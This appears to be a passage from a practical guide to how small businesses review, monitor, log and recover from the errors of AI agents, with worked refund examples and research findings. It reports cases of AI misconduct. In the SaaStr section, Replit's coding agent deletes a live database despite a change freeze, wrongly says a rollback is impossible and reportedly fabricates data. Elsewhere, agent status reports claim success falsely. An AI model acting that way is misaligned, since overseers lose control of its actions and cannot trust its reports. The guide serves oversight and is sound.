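Someone who works alone still has a little separation of duties, because the agent carries out the transaction and the person checks it. They can notice that the agent paid twice or ignored an instruction, but they probably won't notice a mistake in their own instructions. An outsider could, so two sole traders might each send the other ten decisions a month, with the customers' names removed, and ask each other why a refund was allowed.

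Bookkeeping already has a workable way to split duties between two people. 415 Group's *Segregation of Duties* gives the employee most of the daily work, while the owner reviews the bank reconciliations, approves suppliers' invoices and talks to outside advisers. The owner of an agent could similarly review a sample of its actions while the employee runs it.

Even a firm with a good reviewer has nobody checking its agent at night and on holidays. By nine on Monday morning, the shop's agent has paid about 80 refunds since Friday evening, and checking them all would take four hours. A random sample of five refunds is about as likely to include an error whether it is drawn from 80 or from 30, but with the longer list the agent has paid out more money before anyone looks. Over a ten-day Christmas closure, it would pay about 300 refunds, worth 12,000 euros.

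GAO advises managers who can't prevent an error to strengthen and speed up the checks that come afterwards. A shop that closes for Christmas delays those checks, so it should tighten the agent's limits or let it only draft replies. If the agent keeps paying refunds, one of the eight employees could look at the number and total value each day, which takes a minute and requires no knowledge of the returns policy. This would reveal a sudden surge in refunds but not errors that build up slowly.

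The rota needs to name one person for each weekend. This avoids a problem that a charity finance director describes in ICAEW's *Strong controls, weak links*: "One person thinks someone else is checking it."

### The only technical employee

In a software company of five, the one programmer may run the coding agent and also be the only person who can read what it produces. GAO recommends separating duties in IT so that nobody controls every critical stage of a process. The founder can't judge the code, but can check some of its consequences:

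- **Backups:** watch the programmer restore one to a spare system, then look up last week's orders in it.
- **A separate copy:** keep the only password to a second copy of the data, so that neither the programmer nor an agent using the programmer's credentials can delete both.
- **Keys:** go through the list of credentials the agent can reach and ask what each one permits.

Crane didn't know that his token could delete a volume, and a question like the last one might have prompted someone to find out. These checks won't show whether a change to the booking system calculates prices correctly, so the company also needs tests or another programmer. When its own programmer is on holiday, the company should keep the agent out of production, since nobody else could tell what it had broken.

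### An outside bookkeeper or IT contractor

An outside bookkeeper can review the agent's work independently, but usually only once a month, so the money for a wrong refund might have gone weeks earlier. In an hour, the bookkeeper could check 20 refunds. If 10% of the month's refunds were wrong, the bookkeeper would have an 88% chance of finding at least one, assuming they recognised the error. If 1% were wrong, the chance would be 18%.

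An IT contractor can check the agent's settings but seldom knows whether a customer deserved a refund. If the contractor also installed the agent, they are checking their own work.

| Arrangement | Can find | Will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sole trader, the next morning | Double payments; ignored instructions | A wrong rule they wrote themselves |
| Colleague on a weekend rota | An unusual number or total of refunds | A few wrong refunds on a normal day |
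| Founder who can't program | Missing backups; keys nobody can explain | Faulty code |
| Bookkeeper, monthly | Duplicate refunds; refunds with no matching order | False statements in emails; lamps that never came back, unless the shop shares its return records |
| IT contractor, a few times a year | Keys that permit too much; caps that don't work | A refund that breaks the returns policy |

Outside review doesn't transfer the founder's responsibility. The Charity Commission tells trustees that they all remain responsible for a charity's finances after delegating the detailed work, and a founder who hires a bookkeeper is in much the same position.

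### The reviewer who takes the blame

A firm short of people may be tempted to name a reviewer without giving them time to review. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

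One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct display of a critical water level. A reading from another tank misled the operators, who shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the managers had put up with a recurring blockage for weeks rather than shut the reactor down. Elish argues that the operators' mistakes followed from decisions made by people with more control, though she doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong.

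She also describes a more formal version of the problem in aviation, where an autopilot is certified as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot is left to blame. An approval button can have the same effect, because the supplier can point out that the software gave the user a chance to approve or reject the action.

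Suppose the shop's founder sends all 30 refunds to the office manager for approval and allows ten minutes a day, which is 20 seconds per refund. The log will show the office manager's name beside every wrong refund, but not the founder's decision to allow only ten minutes. Donna Wilczek of Basware told ITPro that employees given a long queue with little explanation will "just click through" and take the blame for decisions the system had effectively already made.

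Daria Hvizdalova of Make suggests in the same article that if people approve 99% of what the AI proposes, they probably aren't checking it. But the AI may be right that often, so the founder's occasional invented requests are a better test.

Someone still has to answer for the agent, and Elish agrees that holding humans accountable is reasonable, since machines can't be. But she objects that "human error" usually refers to the operator and not to the people who designed the system. The operator isn't always blamed, however. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that investigators had spent months on the case before the public heard of it, and that the technicians had no way of seeing the fault. An office manager who clicked "approve" is easier to blame, because they seem to have had a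 chance to stop the refund.

Errors in a small firm are less newsworthy than the famous accidents Elish describes, but the founder both designs the process and decides whose fault an error was. The office manager's best protection is a written agreement made before anything goes wrong. It could give the office manager 24 minutes a day to check the three largest refunds and five others, and the authority to refuse any request or switch the agent off. It should also record that nobody checks the remaining 22 refunds and that the founder has accepted that risk. If the founder later cuts the time to ten minutes, the agreement must change to require checks on only the three largest refunds.

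## Are errors found and reversed in time?

Under the office manager's written agreement, nobody reviews 22 of the shop's 30 daily refunds. If one of those 22 is wrong, the shop can find out only by some other means, and by then the money has gone. Repairing the error takes five stages, and a firm can get stuck at any of them.

| Stage | What it needs | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | A signal that reaches a person | An odd count, two records that don't match, or a complaint |
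| Stopped | A way to cut off the agent's access, and someone free to use it | The credential that switches off payments and email |
| Traced | A log of what the agent read and did | The office manager finds the cause and every other refund it affected |
| Reversed | A remedy for each effect | Corrected records; requests to customers to return money |
| Explained | A list of the people affected | An email or call from the founder |

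### How long errors go unnoticed

There is little data on how long errors go unnoticed. The most detailed account, *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), covers 22 failures in a personal assistant system with one human operator. The system ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner's messaging apps. Each failure lasted between 13 hours and 60 days while the automatic checks reported no problems. The system had 4,286 automated tests, but a person found about 70% of the failures by noticing that the output looked wrong. Noticing a failure typically took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it.

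These figures describe one system, and its owner wrote the study with help from Claude, which had also helped to build the system. The study includes only failures that escaped the tests, which was bound to make the tests look weak. It also leaves out any failure that nobody has noticed yet, so the longest delays may be missing. There seem to be no figures on whether small firms take longer than large ones to notice an agent's errors.

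An organisation can't rely on an agent to report problems itself. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models through 24 tasks and introduced one fault into most runs. When a connected system returned an error message, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When the system returned a believable but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%, they did so in only 58.8%. Even that figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Adding an instruction to check every result made no difference. The shop's agent would probably react if the order system were down, but it might well accept a wrong delivery date.

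### Signals that don't need someone at a screen

The simplest signal is an unusual daily count, such as the number of refunds. The payment provider could alert whoever is on the rota when the day's refunds pass 45. If refunds average 30 a day and requests arrive independently, the alert would go off by chance about once in 250 days.

An hourly count would catch the error sooner. Thirty refunds spread evenly over a day is 1.25 an hour, so an alert set for more than six in an hour would go off by chance about three times a year. The runaway agent pays ten an hour and would set it off after about 42 minutes, having paid out 280 euros. Real requests bunch together, so the founder should choose the threshold from a few months of the shop's own records.

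If an agent wrongly pays three of its usual 30 refunds a day, the daily count looks normal, so someone has to compare two records that ought to match. Checking the agent's list against the bank statement reveals a refund that was paid twice or never listed. But if a customer gets a 40-euro refund for a lamp and keeps the lamp, both records correctly show the refund. To catch that error, the office manager would have to compare refunds with the goods in the returns bin. If every refund requires a return, a week with 210 refunds and 189 returned items would leave 21 refunds unexplained, which at 40 euros each would already have cost 840 euros.

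Customers quickly complain when an agent refuses a valid refund or invents a policy, but few write in to say that they received 40 euros too much. Complaints about the shop's agent also arrive in the mailbox that the agent answers. At Who Gives A Crap, an AI agent confirmed a wrong price to the customer who questioned it. The shop should therefore send any message that disputes an earlier answer straight to the office manager.

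| Signal | Time until someone knows | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly count | Under an hour | A runaway agent | Wrong refunds at the normal rate |
| Daily total sent to the founder | Next morning | Unusually large sums | The same |
| Agent's list against the bank statement | A day or more | Double payments; unlisted refunds | Refunds that both records show |
| Refunds against returned goods | A week | Items that never came back | False emails |
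| Complaints | Hours to weeks | Refusals; false statements | Overpayments |

Alarms can fail too. In the system Wu studied, three failed during a nine-hour outage. A quiet-hours setting held back the messages, a check recorded the fault without alerting anyone, and a restart script reported success without testing whether the system worked. Elsewhere in the system, 67 checks had contained no working code for months and passed every time.

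The shop's daily total should therefore arrive even when it is zero, so that a missing message is a warning. It should also be sent by a route that doesn't depend on the agent or its mailbox. The founder can test the hourly alert by lowering its threshold to one refund for an hour. Wu also spent half an hour a week reading the system's output as an ordinary user would, and kept finding more problems this way than the automated checks did. Someone in the shop could read a few of the agent's sent emails in the same way.

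### What a useful log contains

On Tuesday 3 November, the invented shop's agent refunds 40 euros for a lamp that the customer never sent back. The refund is small and within the 30-day window, so no gate holds it. A useful log entry would look like this:

| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 November, 14:12:07 | Matching the entry with other records |
| Instruction | "Resolve customer complaints", version 7, written by the customer-service colleague | Finding other refunds made under the same wording |
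| Data read | Customer's email; order 5518, delivered 19 days earlier; agent's saved note, "lamp returned" | Finding the false premise |
| Action | Refund of 40 euros | Working out the loss |
| Target | Live payment account; card used for order 5518 | Identifying the customer |
| Credential | Refund key for the agent | Knowing which key to switch off |
| Approver | None needed, under 100 euros | Showing which rule let it through |
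| Result | Paid, with the provider's payment number | Confirming that the money left |
| How to undo it | Ask the customer to send back the lamp or the money | Starting the repair |

The "data read" row shows that the error occurred because the agent relied on its own saved note and never opened the return record. The office manager can now search for other refunds that relied on such a note, which would be impossible with only a list of payments.

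No single system is likely to hold all nine fields. The payment provider records the time, amount, card, credential and result. The agent software has to record what the model received, so before buying it, the founder should ask the supplier whether it does this and whether the shop can export the record. The shop can then use the order number to match records from the different systems.

Observer warns that when several companies' systems work in a chain, each may keep its own log while none records what passed between them. For example, when a refund request times out, the agent software's log shows a failed request while the payment provider's shows a completed payment. Only someone with both logs can see that a second attempt would pay the customer twice.

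### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent with write access to its log can ruin the evidence without trying to hide anything, for example by tidying up old files or overwriting a record while repairing a fault. In Wu's system, an agent saved a "task complete" note under a file name that happened to control how the system replied to messages, and the user's messages went unanswered for 13 hours.

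The agent's credential should therefore not let it edit or delete log entries. A daily copy in a mailbox that the agent can't open would protect the shop further. A status report that a program writes about its own work can also be unreliable. One of Wu's weekly reports marked itself as a success even when the model had failed to produce it.

A log also has to show whether a check found that nothing had happened or was unable to look. In the 60-day failure, the operating system had been blocking a backup. The tools for diagnosing the fault lacked permission too, so they returned blank results, which were recorded as normal in the diagnosis.

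Asking the agent what happened is no substitute for checking the log, because the agent's answer may be no more reliable than the confession at PocketOS. Kraishan cites research in which reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, only sometimes mentioned the hints that had influenced them. An agent's explanation may still suggest where to look in the log, and it can then be checked against the entries there.

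### The SaaStr database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out a coding agent from Replit and had declared a freeze on all changes. According to Fortune, the agent still deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze evidently didn't block the agent's access.

When Lemkin asked whether the data could be recovered, the agent said that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) would not work. That was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. He later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's answer. If he had accepted it, the data could have been lost permanently.

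OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an entry in a collection of AI incidents, reports that the agent also fabricated data. It claims the agent did this to cover up the error, but the agent's output can't establish a motive. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and its mention of "permanent data loss" contradicts Fortune's account of the recovery, so it is weak evidence for the details. Fabricated records would be a serious problem whatever caused them, because staff glancing at a table full of believable names could mistake them for real customers. Looking up a few customers whom the staff know personally is a better test than checking that the table isn't empty.

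Early answers about recovery were too pessimistic in other cases as well. Railway's dashboard made PocketOS's backups look unavailable, and Alexey Grigorev couldn't see the copy of his course platform that Amazon still had. Both got their data back. A firm that has lost data should therefore ask a person at the hosting company, rather than the agent, whether the data can be recovered before it rebuilds anything. Recovery isn't always possible, though. Railway staff told the customer who deleted the wrong volume in April 2026 that the data was gone for good.

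Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation would do most to prevent a repeat, because it works even if the agent ignores a freeze.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Once the agent is off, someone has to find where the run went wrong, which researchers call failure attribution. They usually look for the decisive error, which *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

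*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses two measures. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a method picks exactly the right step. Agent accuracy is the share in which it picks the right agent, which is easier because one agent may act many times in a run.

Much of this work uses Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs in which people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues, who built it, found that their best methods, using models that are now old, named the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%. Other researchers have since trained models for the task. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that one of these, AgenTracer, was trained on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. *DCFA* (2026) describes existing methods as often shallow and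 says that they get worse as the record of a run gets longer.

In a more recent Villanova study by Wang and colleagues, Claude marked where the error began in 88 of the runs without seeing the human labels. It chose the exact labelled step in 45% of them, and came within one step in 66% of the short runs and 45% of the long ones, though it was looking for the first error, not the decisive one.

Some of the labels are also questionable. In 21 of the 25 runs where the surrounding software issued the final answer, the agent labelled as at fault is not the coordinating agent.

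A model's guess is therefore a starting point, and a person should check the suggested step against the log. The shop has an easier job than the researchers, because a refund takes about four steps and the office manager can look in the returns bin. The log must include each step's input, though, because without it nobody could tell that the lamp refund began with a false note. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), another test of failure attribution, defines a step's record as its input, output, agent and identifying numbers.

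Errors are even easier to deal with if they are caught before the next step builds on them. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) recommends a check at every step where one takes little effort. For the shop, that would mean looking up the return record before each payment.

### Why going back can fail

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of enterprises in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported lost revenue from agent failures. Many agent systems save copies of the agent's state, called checkpoints, so that a user can return to an earlier one and try again.

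An agent restored to an earlier checkpoint may repeat its mistake, as it would have done in most of the Villanova study's failed runs. For example, if its instructions wrongly give customers 60 days to return an item, it will still allow 60 days after being restored.

A checkpoint also can't restore anything outside the agent's own system. The customer still has the refund and the false email, but the restored agent has no record of either, so it may do the job again.

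Payment companies have a standard protection against duplicate payments. Each request carries a reference number, and the company pays only once if the same number arrives twice. An ordinary program resends the same number when it retries a payment, but a language model writes the request afresh and may make up a new number, so the second payment looks like a separate transaction. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with a simulated bank that checked for duplicates. The agent paid twice in all ten trials where it returned to a checkpoint after paying, and in none of the ten without a checkpoint. They also found reports of repeated actions, such as emails sent twice, or similar problems in 12 agent frameworks.

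A crash can cause a payment error whether the agent pays first or records the payment first. If it pays first, a crash before it records the payment leads to a second payment. If it records the payment first, a crash before it pays means that the customer never gets the money. Wu and colleagues forced a failure between the two steps in 96 test workflows. Recovery repeated or skipped the action in 90 of them when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first. Because the failure always came at the worst moment, these figures don't measure how often such errors happen in practice.

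In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied failures that arose naturally while agents worked in a simulated set of apps. The agents wrote short programs that made several changes in a row. When a program failed partway through, the earlier changes had already taken effect, and the agent usually rewrote the program and ran it again.

Trofimov and Novikov examined 143 cases where the database confirmed a half-finished job and the outcome was clear. In 30 of them, the agent's attempt to recover did harm. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate the rate at about 25%, with a plausible range of 16% to 34%. Of the harmful attempts, 20 duplicated something, 4 deleted data and 6 made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. In all 30 cases, the harm remained when the agent's run ended.

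Nearly all the confirmed cases came from a shopping app, which makes them relevant to the invented shop. But most of the models were old, and only 9 of the 200 cases in the full sample involved models from 2026. The harm rate was 30% for models from before 2025 and 15% for later ones, though most of the later cases came from one small model.

Blocking every request that matches an earlier one could have stopped all the harm in 14 to 18 of the 30 bad recoveries, but it would also have blocked necessary requests in 30 cases. For example, a customer who bought two identical lamps, both broken, is owed two identical refunds. The payment system should instead use the shop's records, not the model, to tie each refund to one item on one order, and reject a second refund for that item.

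*Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes recovery systems that save the result of each completed action and return it to the restored agent, so that the agent doesn't repeat the action. A shop without such a system can do something similar by hand. Before restarting the agent, the office manager reads the payment log, closes every case the agent has already paid, and corrects the faulty instruction or note. The agent then starts with only the open cases.

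### Telling customers and keeping the records

The shop can use the log to find out whom to contact. For the lamp, it needs to email one customer and ask for either the lamp or the 40 euros. For a false statement about the returns policy, it needs to send a correction to everyone who received the statement, including people who never complained. The founder should write or approve these messages, because an agent that still has the false note might repeat it. The messages should say what happened, what the shop has already put right and whether the customer has to do anything. If the agent sent personal data to the wrong person, EU data protection law may also require the shop to notify the regulator within 72 hours of finding out.

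The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. Providers, the companies that develop such a system or sell it under their own name, must build it to record events automatically. Both the provider and the business using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. These duties, like the Act's others for high-risk systems, start in December 2027 at the earliest. They probably won't apply to the shop, so it would be keeping its log by choice.

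Six months may be too short for the shop, because a wrong rule can go unnoticed for longer than that and the founder would want to find every refund it affected. But the shop can't keep the whole log forever, because it contains customers' emails, and EU data protection law doesn't let a business keep personal data for longer than it needs it. The shop could delete the text of the emails after six months and keep the order number, amount, instruction version and result for as long as it keeps its accounts.
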